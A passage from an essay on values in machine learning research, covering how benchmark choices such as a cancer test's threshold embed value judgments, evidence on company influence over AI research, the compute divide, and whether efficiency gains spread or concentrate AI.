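Sterkenburg nonetheless agrees that designers can't avoid relying on reasons unrelated to truth. The researchers who built an early digit reader used squared error partly because their training procedure needed a smooth function. Theorists often assume that examples are drawn independently from one fixed source to keep the mathematics manageable. These are reasons of convenience, and it would be odd to call them political, so a method can reflect many values in the philosophers' sense without favoring any group.

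### Setting the threshold of a cancer test

Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate each patient's risk of cancer from a scan, and doctors must decide how high the estimate should be before they order a biopsy. The table gives invented results for 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have cancer.

| | Biopsy at a risk of 50% or more | Biopsy at a risk of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 35 | 47 |
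| Cancers missed | 15 | 3 |
| Needless biopsies | 20 | 88 |
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Total harm if a missed cancer is as bad as a needless biopsy | 35 | 91 |
| Total harm if a missed cancer is nine times as bad | 155 | 115 |

If the model's estimates are reliable, the threshold that does the least harm is:

threshold = harm of a needless biopsy / (harm of a needless biopsy + harm of a missed cancer)

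If a missed cancer and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for flagging a scan is a 50% probability of cancer. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Doctors cannot work out from scans, however many they have, how much worse a missed cancer is. If a benchmark ranks systems by plain accuracy, its makers have in effect chosen to treat the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without thinking about it.

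Richard Rudner used a similar case in 1953 to attack the value-free ideal. He argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge how bad it would be to be wrong. Sterkenburg repeats Johnson's example of a program that has to recognize human shapes. People would put up with more mistakes if the program switched on an office light than if it steered a car.

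Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let others decide what to do. This works quite well for the cancer test, whose developers could publish the risk estimates and the results at every threshold and leave the choice to doctors and patients. It works less well on a leaderboard, because ranking entries requires a single number.

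Isaac Levi replied in 1960 that a scientist who joins a profession adopts its standards and so need not make a fresh moral judgment each time. On this view, a student who reports accuracy because everyone else does has a fair excuse. But the judgment then falls to the community that settled on accuracy.

Heather Douglas points out that values also enter earlier, before anyone accepts a hypothesis. In studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer in rats, experts disagreed about which tissue samples were cancerous, and a cautious expert would count more of the doubtful ones. Similarly, if the doctors who labeled the training scans for the hospital's model called doubtful ones cancer, the model's risk estimates will be higher, and publishing every threshold won't correct the estimates.

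Douglas rejects the value-free ideal but still limits the role of values. A value has a direct role when it is a reason for a choice, and an indirect role when it helps decide how much evidence is enough. Values may play a direct role in deciding what to study, but must not play one in deciding what is true. A laboratory may therefore work on cancer instead of baldness because cancer kills people, but a developer's wish to sell a cancer-detection model is no reason to believe that it finds 47 cancers out of 50. The harm that a false claim would do is, however, a good reason to test more patients before making it. Choosing the model's threshold for flagging cancer is a decision about what to do, so patients' interests can count directly.

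### From choices to power

People in this debate tend to treat three claims as one: that the field's goals involve choices, that these choices have political effects, and that the effects favour the powerful. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the defences of the field do not answer all three.

The claim that the goals involve choices is hard to deny. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) compares benchmarks to IQ tests, whose makers also have to decide which abilities count. "Intelligent" both describes people and praises them, so a test of intelligence can't be purely descriptive. People also chose the tasks in the benchmarks SuperGLUE and HELM. SuperGLUE averages scores on eight tasks that test understanding of English. HELM, which came later, also tests whether models recognize toxic language, and it reports several measures so that the others aren't neglected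 in favor of accuracy. Kuhn's list, combined with Sterkenburg's work, shows that some choices are better than others for reaching the truth, but it doesn't refute the claim that they are choices.

To show that a choice has political effects, a critic needs a case in which another reasonable choice would have treated people differently. Examples include the sleeping drug and an average score that hides errors on minority accents. The best reply is Hardt's finding that model rankings stay consistent across datasets, since the choice of dataset has little effect when the same model ranks first on all of them. But this finding doesn't address objections to the choice of task or threshold.

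A high score also doesn't establish that a model helps anyone. Kou (2024), in *From Model Performance to Claim*, asks researchers to justify claims about benefits as carefully as they justify scores, and quotes a warning that many accurate diagnostic tools "have failed to yield benefits to patients". A model can also be useful when its score falls short. In Kou's invented example, a supposedly 95% accurate system for spotting misinformation reaches only 85% when another team tries it, but still saves human moderators some work. Defenders who say that better scores are good for everyone need evidence of how the models affect people such as these patients and moderators.

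None of the philosophical arguments can show that the effects favour the powerful. One could accept everything Longino and Douglas say and still not know who gains from a particular benchmark. In the cancer example, a hospital that earns money from biopsies might prefer a low threshold and an insurer a high one, but neither preference specifically helps a large technology company. Donoho's argument does count against the claim, because a poor laboratory gains a great deal when data, code and tests are free. Sutton's argument doesn't rebut it, because if progress comes mainly from computing power, the critics have good reason to worry about who owns the computers.

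### Who can pay for large models

The economic defence of industry leadership starts from cost. Donoho, who has little sympathy for the largest companies, wrote in 2023 that they were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on training large language models and would go on to spend billions, far beyond any academic laboratory's budget. Companies can raise that money because investors expect to earn it back from customers. Universities could not have built most of these models on their present budgets.

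Companies also give some of their work away. Facebook's PyTorch became a standard tool for researchers in many fields. Google released BERT, an influential language model, in 2018, and a university group could adapt it to a new task with a single graphics card. Donoho praises Meta, as Facebook is now called, for sharing both PyTorch and its Llama language models.

Companies often do this out of self-interest, as critics point out, but that is a weak objection. Sterkenburg borrows a distinction between what motivates an act and what justifies it, with the example of a politician who owns nursing homes and votes for better care for the elderly. The policy may be right even if the politician votes for it selfishly. Similarly, a company may release software so that students learn it before applying for jobs there, and the students may still benefit.

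A stronger objection is that the releases can stop. Donoho complains that the large laboratories other than Meta often kept their data and models to themselves, turning a technology that began as a public good into private property. The risk depends on what the company released. Researchers can keep using and improving open-source code whatever the company does later, and Meta handed PyTorch over to an independent foundation in 2022. They can also keep an old model's weights, but the model soon falls behind, and they can't afford to train its successor. PyTorch is therefore better evidence than Llama that a company's releases can be of lasting use to researchers.

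Donoho thought secrecy would not protect companies for long, and quoted a leaked memo in which an employee of one of them wrote "we have no moat". But that is one person's opinion from 2023, and a laboratory that waits for rivals to release something still depends on their decisions.

### What demand shows and leaves out

Defenders of industry also treat customer demand as a sign of public benefit. People don't usually pay for things they consider useless, and a company that misjudges what they want loses money, a check that grant committees don't face. If millions of people pay for dictation software, it probably saves them time, whether or not its makers' research papers discuss benefits to society.

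The argument is strongest for products that buyers can judge for themselves. Someone who dictates an email sees at once whether the text is right. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool may not find out for years whether patients live longer, and until then it relies on the developers' claims. Its purchase shows that it expects a benefit, which is weaker evidence than a measured benefit.

Demand also leaves out people who can't pay. Suppose an improvement to English dictation is worth $2 a year to each of 20 million people, and a working system for the clinic's language is worth far more than that to each of its 50,000 speakers, who can afford only $2 a year. The English improvement could bring in $40 million a year and the other system $100,000. If each costs $1 million to build, a company will sensibly build only the first. The price reflects what people can spend, which for the poorer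 group is a bad guide to how much they need the product. Defenders can reply that cheaper models will eventually reach the smaller language too, but this depends on whether anyone finds it worthwhile to adapt them.

Machine learning also harms people who are not customers, such as the applicants when a bank buys a model to assess loans. If the model wrongly rejects people in one district, the bank may hardly notice, because it never learns which of them would have repaid. Other examples are people whose recordings or photographs were used as training data without their consent. Economists call such effects externalities, and they don't regard a healthy market as evidence that the effects are small. The usual remedy is a rule or a tax, which could deal with the harm while leaving companies in the lead, so this objection applies more to unregulated industry than to industry as such.

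### Universities explore, companies develop

A more modest defence is that academia and industry can share the work. Academics test unusual ideas that may never prove useful, and companies spend the money needed to make the promising ones work. AlexNet is an example. It was developed at a university, and large companies then hired its creators and built products on the idea.

Predicting the shape of proteins is an even better example. Since 1994 a group of scientists has run CASP, a contest in which researchers predict a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. Competitors improved gradually for years. Then DeepMind entered with far more computing power and did much better than all previous methods, and its researchers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Donoho complains that the company got the credit for a contest that others had kept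 going for decades, but neither side could easily have done what the other did. Scientists also chose this problem long before it had a mass market, which is a reason not to rely on demand to set goals.

The division between universities that explore and companies that develop is not always neat. Google researchers, for example, invented the Transformer. Universities can explore only where small experiments are informative. An idea whose benefits appear only in a huge training run looks like a failure in a small laboratory, so companies have no reason to pick it up. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li suggest that funders should deliberately put more money into unfashionable approaches. Universities could do this work well if they had the funding.

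When companies share their research, outsiders can also use and check it. DeepMind published the code of AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein structures, in 2021, so biologists could run it on their own proteins and look for its mistakes. If the company had announced only the system's test score, they would have learned that the problem could be solved but not how.

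## Does company involvement change what researchers aim for?

Company ties became much more common among the most cited machine learning papers between 2008/09 and 2018/19, and nearly all of those papers emphasize performance. Companies may have steered the field toward performance by choosing what to fund and by controlling the data, computers and jobs that researchers need. Or they may have hired people who already valued it. Universities and companies may also have both pursued performance because both could see that larger neural networks kept giving better results.

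Birhane and colleagues call company influence only "consistent with" values that centralize power. They do not choose among company steering, hiring, and a shared response to good results as explanations. Steering would have produced what they found, but either of the others could have too.

Hiring by companies is especially easy to mistake for influence on what researchers aim for. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, all at universities, of whom 60 work on accuracy and 40 study which people the models fail. Companies then hire 30 of the 60. Now every company researcher works on accuracy, compared with 30 of the 70 who stayed at universities, or 43%. A survey would find a 57-percentage-point gap between the two groups, even though nobody has changed their goals and 60% of the field still works on accuracy.

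If companies steer the field with their money, other funders could steer it elsewhere. But if researchers simply follow what works, a government that bought them the same computers would probably get much the same research.

### Why one study finds 79% and another 11%

Estimates of how many papers involve companies differ by a factor of seven. Birhane and colleagues found a company tie in 79% of the most cited papers of 2018/19. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They found that companies funded 4% of the papers from 2016, 11% from 2020 and 9% from 2022.

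The two studies count different things. Gnewuch and Ruas rely on Scopus, a catalogue of research that takes the names of funders mainly from papers' acknowledgments. People rarely thank their employer for their salary, so a paper that Google employees wrote at Google can appear in the data as having no funder. Birhane and colleagues count authors' employers as well as funding, and subtracting one of their figures from another separates the two:

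| Share of the most cited papers | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one company author | 24% | 55% |
| Company funding but no company author | 21% | 24% |
| Any company tie | 45% | 79% |

Looking only at funding therefore shrinks the gap to about 24% against 11%. The comparison is still rough, since a paper with a company author can also acknowledge a company grant. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of papers. Birhane and colleagues read only the most cited papers, and company-funded papers are cited more often than others. Gnewuch and Ruas included papers regardless of citation count, and they left out NeurIPS because their version of Scopus did not match it. They also treat their figures as a lower bound, because researchers sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder and companies may give computing time or data instead of money.

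Authorship accounts for 31 of the 34 points by which company ties grew, while the share of papers with company funding but no company author hardly changed in ten years. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, found much the same in a larger set of papers. They searched the text of 10,772 papers that NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR, a computer vision conference, published from 2015 to 2019. The share of papers with both university and company authors rose by about 3.6 percentage points a year, the purely academic share fell by 2.9, and the purely corporate share held steady. Between 15% and 20% of the purely academic papers named a company in their acknowledgments, with no clear trend. That search looked only for company names, so it would also count papers that simply thanked someone who worked at a company.

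If companies steer academics more than they used to, they probably do it by working with them rather than by giving more grants. A company co-author can influence the choice of problem, data and test from the start. But readers can't tell from a joint paper who influenced whom, since it may come from a professor with a part-time company job, a student on an internship or a new employee finishing a thesis chapter.

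Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that company funding fell after 2020 partly because companies were turning away from conferences. For example, Meta described LLaMA in a preprint, and OpenAI published its GPT-4 report on its own website. Both examples date from 2023, after the study's data end, so they illustrate the idea but don't explain the decline. They also show that a count of conference papers can fall while companies become more important.

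### What researchers without company ties value

If companies gave the field its goals, researchers without company ties should value those goals less. Birhane and colleagues do not break their results down by affiliation or by year, even in their appendices. For performance, however, their totals limit how large the difference could be.

Their sample has 47 papers from the earlier period. If 45% of these had company ties, about 26 did not. Only 4 of all 100 papers fail to uphold performance. Even if all 4 were among the 26, the other 22 (85%) would still value it. The same calculation for other values gives weaker limits:

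| Value | Papers without it, out of 100 | Fewest of the 26 early papers without company ties that can have it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 4 | 22 (85%) |
| Generalization | 11 | 15 (58%) |
| Building on past work | 12 | 14 (54%) |
| Efficiency | 16 | 10 (38%) |
| Novelty | 23 | 3 (12%) |

Researchers therefore cared about performance in 2008 even on papers with no company involvement. The limit is too loose to be much use for efficiency, where Birhane and colleagues' argument about power is most specific. Efficiency could have been a value in anywhere from 38% to 100% of these early papers.

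Even the result for performance shows little about what makes papers differ, because the label is so broad. In Birhane and colleagues' appendices, it covers a sentence saying that deeper networks are harder to train. Nearly any engineering paper would earn such a label somewhere in its introduction, regardless of who wrote or funded it.

Birhane and colleagues also ran their labeling programs on NeurIPS papers going back to 1987, looking only for performance, accuracy and the state of the art, terms on which the programs did better than on most others. The estimated frequencies of these terms rise gradually. The team sees this as a sign that the field's present values were not inevitable, but urges caution. A gradual rise would fit both growing company involvement and the spread of benchmarks since the late 1980s, so the timing does not favor either explanation.

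Jiang and colleagues studied abstracts from 32 subfields of computer science, dated 2013 to 2022, and found that papers on computer architecture (the design of processors) and operating systems also emphasize efficiency and performance. Processor designers have reason to want speed even without corporate influence. Machine learning may likewise have picked up these values simply because it is a branch of engineering.

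This evidence is suggestive at best. Companies also make processors and operating systems, so research in that field is a poor guide to what researchers would value without them. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether funding makes a difference, leaving that to future work. They did find that papers in more interdisciplinary subfields, such as computational biology and human-computer interaction, mention efficiency and novelty less and openness more. Even in those subfields, papers mentioned performance more often over time.

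Counting words may not reliably measure how researchers' values change over time. Jiang and colleagues found that seven of the ten values they tracked became more common in AI abstracts, and they think researchers have learned to state their values more clearly. If so, the increase may reflect a change in how people write abstracts rather than in what they want from their research.

### Companies and universities at the same conference

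Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, compared company and university papers more directly. They drew 100 papers at random from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing, and classified the contribution or contributions each one offered. Fifty papers had only academic authors (counting government institutes as academic), 44 had at least one company author, and 6 involved non-profits but no company.

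| Contribution | 50 academic papers | 44 papers with a company author |
|---|---|---|
| Record score, overall or under set restrictions | 36 (72 per 100 papers) | 33 (75 per 100 papers) |
| New dataset | 10 (20%) | 16 (36%) |
| New pre-trained model | 2 (4%) | 5 (11%) |
| Analysis of existing models or methods | 11 (22%) | 5 (11%) |
| Ethics | 2 (4%) | 1 (2%) |

Academics and teams with company authors claimed records at almost exactly the same rate, but the sizes of their improvements differed. The other rows may reflect a division of labor, in which companies supply more of the datasets and models and academics do more of the analysis. That would make sense, since analysis needs less computing power. But the numbers are small enough that chance alone could produce these differences.

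Company researchers don't seem to neglect social questions either, at least by a crude measure. Hagendorff and Meding searched for words such as "fairness", "privacy" and "transparency" and found a difference of only about 3 percentage points between academic and company papers.

In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) used a language model, with human supervision, to sort the contents of 16,067 "Limitations" sections from EMNLP and ACL, another language conference. Papers whose authors all worked for large companies were less likely to mention limits of scope, such as testing only a few languages or only small models, than papers with no large-company authors (56.6% against 63.6%). Company authors may be less candid about how far their results generalize, or they may have fewer such limits to report because they can afford to test larger models. The study shows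 only a correlation, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Other differences were less clear. For example, 9.8% of the company papers and 13.4% of the others mentioned a lack of data, a gap that could be due to chance.

These similarities are evidence against the idea that company researchers have a separate set of goals. Companies may still have changed everyone's goals, because a comparison within one conference cannot detect an influence that has already reached everybody there. Academics who need to publish at the same conferences, before the same reviewers, will pursue the same benchmark records regardless of where the preference for records began. Aitken and colleagues cite interviews in which language researchers described benchmark improvements as "the only results that are self-justifying to reviewers".

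### When a project becomes too expensive

Companies can also change what researchers work on without changing what they value. A researcher who cares about accuracy may drop a project because it needs 1,000 graphics chips and start one that needs four.

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, examined 650 notable models and identified the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these compute-heavy models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, companies working alone built about 81% of them. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), whom Aitken and colleagues also cite, found a steeper change, with industry's share of large AI models rising from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The two studies probably define a large model differently and may treat joint projects differently, but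 both show that companies came to build most large models.

The divide is narrower in everyday research. Besiroglu and colleagues recorded the hardware reported in 2,333 NeurIPS 2021 papers. On average, teams with company authors used hardware about five times as powerful as other teams' hardware. Roughly 30% of the company teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics. The rest used hardware no more powerful than what some academics had, so most of this company research would have been possible at a well-equipped university.

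Besiroglu and colleagues also looked for signs that academics leave a subject as it becomes more expensive. They counted terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021, across 25 subfields. When these terms became 10% more common in a subfield, the share of its papers by academics alone fell by 1.73%. In language modeling the fall was 2.76%. Use of the terms grew by 33.0% on average in company abstracts, compared with 17.8% in academic ones.

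High costs may have driven academics out. Or companies may have moved into subfields with commercial promise, such as machine translation, and brought their computers with them. The academic-only share can also fall without any academic leaving. If a professor starts writing papers with a former student who now works at Google, those papers don't count as academic-only, even though the professor still works on the same subject.

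Many academics have responded by studying or adapting models that companies built. At NeurIPS, the number of papers investigating Google's language model BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference. In Aitken and colleagues' sample from EMNLP 2022, 87 of the 100 papers used at least one pre-trained model, which is a model already trained on a large collection of data. The share was 86% both for academics and for teams with company authors. Nearly all of these models came from companies.

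Aitken and colleagues argue that the field relies on companies far more than one would expect. Companies were involved in most of the datasets, models and earlier records from 2022 on which their sample's papers most depended, but in only 13.3% of that year's papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language research. That is a low baseline, because 44% of the papers in their own sample had company authors, so leading conferences already have a much larger company presence than the archive as a whole. Part of the gap may show only that prominent papers cite other prominent papers. Aitken and colleagues, including Mohamed Abdalla, who helped write the comparison with tobacco companies, say that their work is "not proof of industry capture".

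Reliance on companies can still affect research. If the two students with the speech trick adapt a company's model for the clinic, the company's choices determine which languages the model already partly handles, what kinds of recordings it can process, and which changes are easy to make. A count of values would miss this influence because the students still value performance, as they did before.

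A company may even hope that outside researchers will study its kind of model. Besiroglu and colleagues mention OPT, a set of language models whose creators at Meta hoped that releasing it would help outsiders work on problems such as bias and toxic output. These problems are worth studying, and the outsiders chose them freely. But they are problems with Meta's kind of model, and working on them leaves researchers less time for other kinds.

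The evidence that companies influenced the course of research is much better than the evidence that they influenced its values. Companies built most of the large models, researchers used those models heavily, and few universities could have built substitutes. Research would probably have taken a different course if Google had not released BERT. The "performance" label used by Birhane and colleagues does not capture this sort of change. They gave it to a sentence describing a method that took 450 graphics chips three or four days to run, and the same label would apply to a method that runs overnight on one computer.

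Counting values also cannot show whether companies changed how performance is defined. Researchers in 2008 and 2018 might both have praised accuracy but tested it on datasets of very different sizes or averaged it over different groups of people. To find out, someone would have to compare the tests used in each paper.

### Narrower topics, more citations

Company involvement could narrow a field if everyone ends up working on what companies find promising. According to Hagendorff and Meding, *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that private-sector machine learning research covers a less diverse range of topics than academic research does.

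Gnewuch and Ruas found a small difference in the same direction. In company-funded papers, 77% of citations went to the ten fields those papers cited most. The figure was 75% for papers with public or non-profit funding and 72% for papers with no acknowledged funder. All three groups cited mostly computer science, though papers with public or non-profit funding leaned somewhat more toward theory.

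These are comparisons between groups of papers, so they do not establish that companies made academic research narrower. A company with a product to improve would naturally cover fewer topics than universities, where researchers have different interests. The field as a whole narrows only if academics follow the companies, or if companies grow while academic research shrinks.

Hagendorff and Meding have some evidence that academics follow companies in choosing research topics. They tracked the words "adversarial" and "reinforcement" in papers. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding good results. "Adversarial" can refer to a way of generating realistic images or to attempts to fool a model. Companies took up these subjects in their papers roughly two years before academics did. Hagendorff and Meding conclude that industry sets trends, and they regard this as good for scientific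 progress.

However, companies' early work on a subject doesn't show that they caused others to take it up. If companies hire the academics who work on the most promising new subjects, company papers on those subjects will multiply first, and university papers will catch up once new students have trained. Two terms are also a small and favorable sample, since anyone choosing them in 2020 already knew that they had caught on. And some of the "adversarial" work involves looking for weaknesses in models, which companies would be unlikely to do if they only wanted to promote their products.

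Companies could plausibly influence what others study through citations, because researchers tend to build on the papers they cite. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no acknowledged funder. Some of the study's other claims about citations are weaker than they sound.

Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers have a high citation impact, against 4% and 2% in the other groups. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. Because the groups have different h-indices, they face different bars:

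| Funding | Papers | h-index | h-index divided by papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 570 | 12% |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 893 | 4% |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 380 | 2% |

A paper with company funding needed 570 citations to count, while one with public or non-profit funding needed 893. The 12% and 4% figures therefore measure different things, and the medians are a better guide.

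Gnewuch and Ruas also report a correlation of 0.133 between type of funding and citations, and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. But the share of variation is normally the square of the correlation, which here is less than 2%, so funding type would be a very weak predictor of how many citations a paper gets.

The paper's title describes company-funded research as more insular. Company-funded papers cite other company-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than papers in general do, but papers in the other two groups cite their own group by an even larger margin on the same measure. This is better evidence that researchers cite people in similar circumstances than that companies have formed a closed circle.

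Even a large lead in citations for company papers would not show whether companies steer researchers' goals. Hagendorff and Meding point out that companies may simply hire academics who were already successful. Some citations also record the use of a tool, so a biologist who cites PyTorch may have no interest in Meta's goals.

### Studies that could identify a cause

The simplest next step would be to sort the 100 papers that Birhane and colleagues annotated by company ties and compare the values expressed in each group. The annotations are public, so this would take little work. By their figures, about 63 papers have a company tie and 37 do not. With groups that small, a difference of less than about 15 percentage points in the share of papers that express efficiency as a value could easily be due to chance. A larger sample would make smaller differences detectable, but it could not show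 whether companies change researchers' aims or hire researchers who already share theirs.

Following the same researchers before and after they join a company would do better. Suppose 60% of their papers mention scaling up before the move and 80% do afterwards. Over the same years, the figure for similar researchers who stay at universities rises from 50% to 65%. The effect of the move is then:

effect = (80 − 60) − (65 − 50) = 5 percentage points

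In this invented case, the gap between the groups grows from 10 points to 15. Companies' choice of whom to hire would account for the initial 10 points, and the move itself for at most the other 5. The 15-point rise among those who stayed might come from fashion, good results or company influence on the whole field. People may also change jobs because they have already decided to change subjects, so a study would need to check whether their papers had begun to shift a few years before the move. It could also look at people who move from companies back to universities, whose aims should shift the other way if the employer matters.

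Sudden changes in funding could reveal how money affects researchers who stay in academia. When a company closes a grant program for business reasons, researchers could compare what the laboratories that lost support study over the next few years with what similar laboratories study. They could also compare applicants who barely won a company grant with those who barely missed one, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. If the winners moved toward larger models and the others did not, hiring could not explain the difference. If academics given free computing time from a public source used it to do just what company researchers do, that would suggest that computing power matters more than who provides it.

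Any such study should also hide the authors' names, employers and acknowledgments from the people who label the papers, because they might judge the same sentence about scaling up more harshly if they knew Google wrote it. This won't always work, because labelers can guess where a paper came from if it describes thousands of machines. The labels would also need to be more specific than "performance" and "efficiency". They should record whether a paper reports its average score or its score for the worst-served group, how much data and hardware its method needs, and whether its authors use a gain in efficiency to cut costs or to build something bigger.

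## Does efficiency spread AI or concentrate it?

Defenders of the field expect more efficient methods to bring good models within reach of small laboratories. Birhane and colleagues found that influential papers mostly praise efficiency as a way to scale up, and they worry that the richest institutions will use the gains to pull further ahead. Both can happen at once, so the answer depends on whether one measures total computing worldwide, what a small budget can buy, or how far a small laboratory lags behind the richest one.

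### Why cheaper computing can mean more computing

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines would not save coal. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes him calling the opposite view "wholly a confusion of ideas". Better engines made power from coal cheaper, so people found more uses for it. Economists call this extra consumption a rebound effect. If it outweighs the original saving, total consumption rises, which is Jevons's paradox.

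The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If e is 0.5, a 1% cut in price raises purchases by about 0.5%. Suppose the cost per unit falls sixfold, sellers pass on the whole saving, and e stays constant. People then buy 6^e times as much, and each unit takes a sixth of the resources:

total resource use, compared with before = 6^e / 6 = 6^(e − 1)

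Take a dictation service that transcribes 1,000 hours of speech a month with $600 of compute, before its cost per hour falls sixfold:

| Elasticity, e | Hours transcribed afterwards | Compute bill | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,449 | $245 | 0.41 times |
| 1 | 6,000 | $600 | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 14,697 | $1,470 | 2.4 times |

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) treats demand for computing as elastic. Models that reason at length can use any saving to reason more, so even if software became 1,000 times more efficient, developers would probably put the gain into deeper reasoning and wider use. Evidence from customers is more mixed. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens (pieces of text) handled by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Demand was inelastic overall, because many customers paid for expensive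 models when a cheap one was available. But some very cheap, fast models attracted so many new tasks that people used more tokens in total. Neither source settles how elastic demand is for AI as a whole. A customer who ignores today's cheapest model might still use far more AI if every model became cheaper.

Google reported that the energy used by a median text prompt to its Gemini apps fell 33-fold in one year. If the average prompt improved as much as the median one, total energy use would still rise once people sent more than 33 times as many prompts. The average may have improved less, since the median doesn't reflect how much energy the most demanding prompts use. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites Google's figure alongside data showing that the total impact has worsened. Those data cover data centers in general, and demand might have grown without the efficiency gains, so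 they are consistent with Jevons's paradox but don't prove it. In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) argue that policy should address rebound effects and the market pressures behind AI's growth.

A rebound can either spread AI or concentrate it. Total computing might rise because ten thousand clinics start transcribing their consultations, or because one company trains a bigger model.

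### What a small budget buys

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of an efficiency gain, adapting a distinction that *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) drew for data efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which helps rich developers too.

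Suppose the two students' laboratory can spend $10,000 on training a model and the richest company can spend $1 billion. A new method then makes everyone's training six times as efficient.

| | Students' laboratory | Richest company | Company's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training budget | $10,000 | $1 billion | 100,000 times |
| What the budget is worth after the gain, at the old efficiency | $60,000 | $6 billion | 100,000 times |

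A model that used to cost $50,000 to train now costs about $8,300, so the students can afford it. Their access has improved a great deal in absolute terms, but the company still has 100,000 times their budget.

Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to classify ImageNet pictures with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 in 2021, because both chips and methods had improved.

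For methods alone, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To find out how much extra compute helps when the method stays the same, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama, each trained with one recipe. On their scale:

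capability = 0.168 × ln(compute) + quality of the method

Among the most capable models, the quality of the method rose by about 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would need exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 5.9, times as much compute. This estimate is rough because the three Llama families give different estimates of how much compute helps. Allowing for that, the annual gain could be equivalent to anything from no extra compute to 50 times as much.

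Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in models' capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had tended to estimate.

The compute needed to match an existing model may be falling even faster than that. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and estimates that the requirement fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. This figure is more relevant to a small laboratory, which usually wants to match a good model rather than build the best one.

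*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) also finds the largest reductions in compute below the frontier. It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

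Savings like these can depend on a large model that somebody has already trained. The last model in the 50-fold comparison is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model it had already trained. The compute figure for Minitron appears to cover only the retraining afterwards. A laboratory without a large model to start from could not have built Minitron with so little compute.

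### Using a model that someone else trained

A small group doesn't need to train a model if another developer releases one. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive proprietary ones within a year.

The Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention to how capable models can be built with fewer resources. When it released the weights of its V3 model in December 2024, it put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Stanford's AI Index makes a similar point with OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which does about as well on several benchmarks as xAI's far larger Grok 4.

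In December 2026 Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. If Opus costs $1 per attempt, each success costs about $1.18 with Opus and 15 cents with Ergo. A programmer who can quickly spot a failure would save a lot of money with Ergo. But Ergo fails more than twice as often as Opus, and somebody has to find and fix those failures.

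Open weights therefore let many more people use and adapt a capable model, but do less to increase the number who can build one. Ergo's users depend on Amazon for the next version, just as Llama's users depend on Meta. OLMo is an exception because a non-profit built it, and publicly funded models could be exceptions too.

### The distance to the richest laboratory

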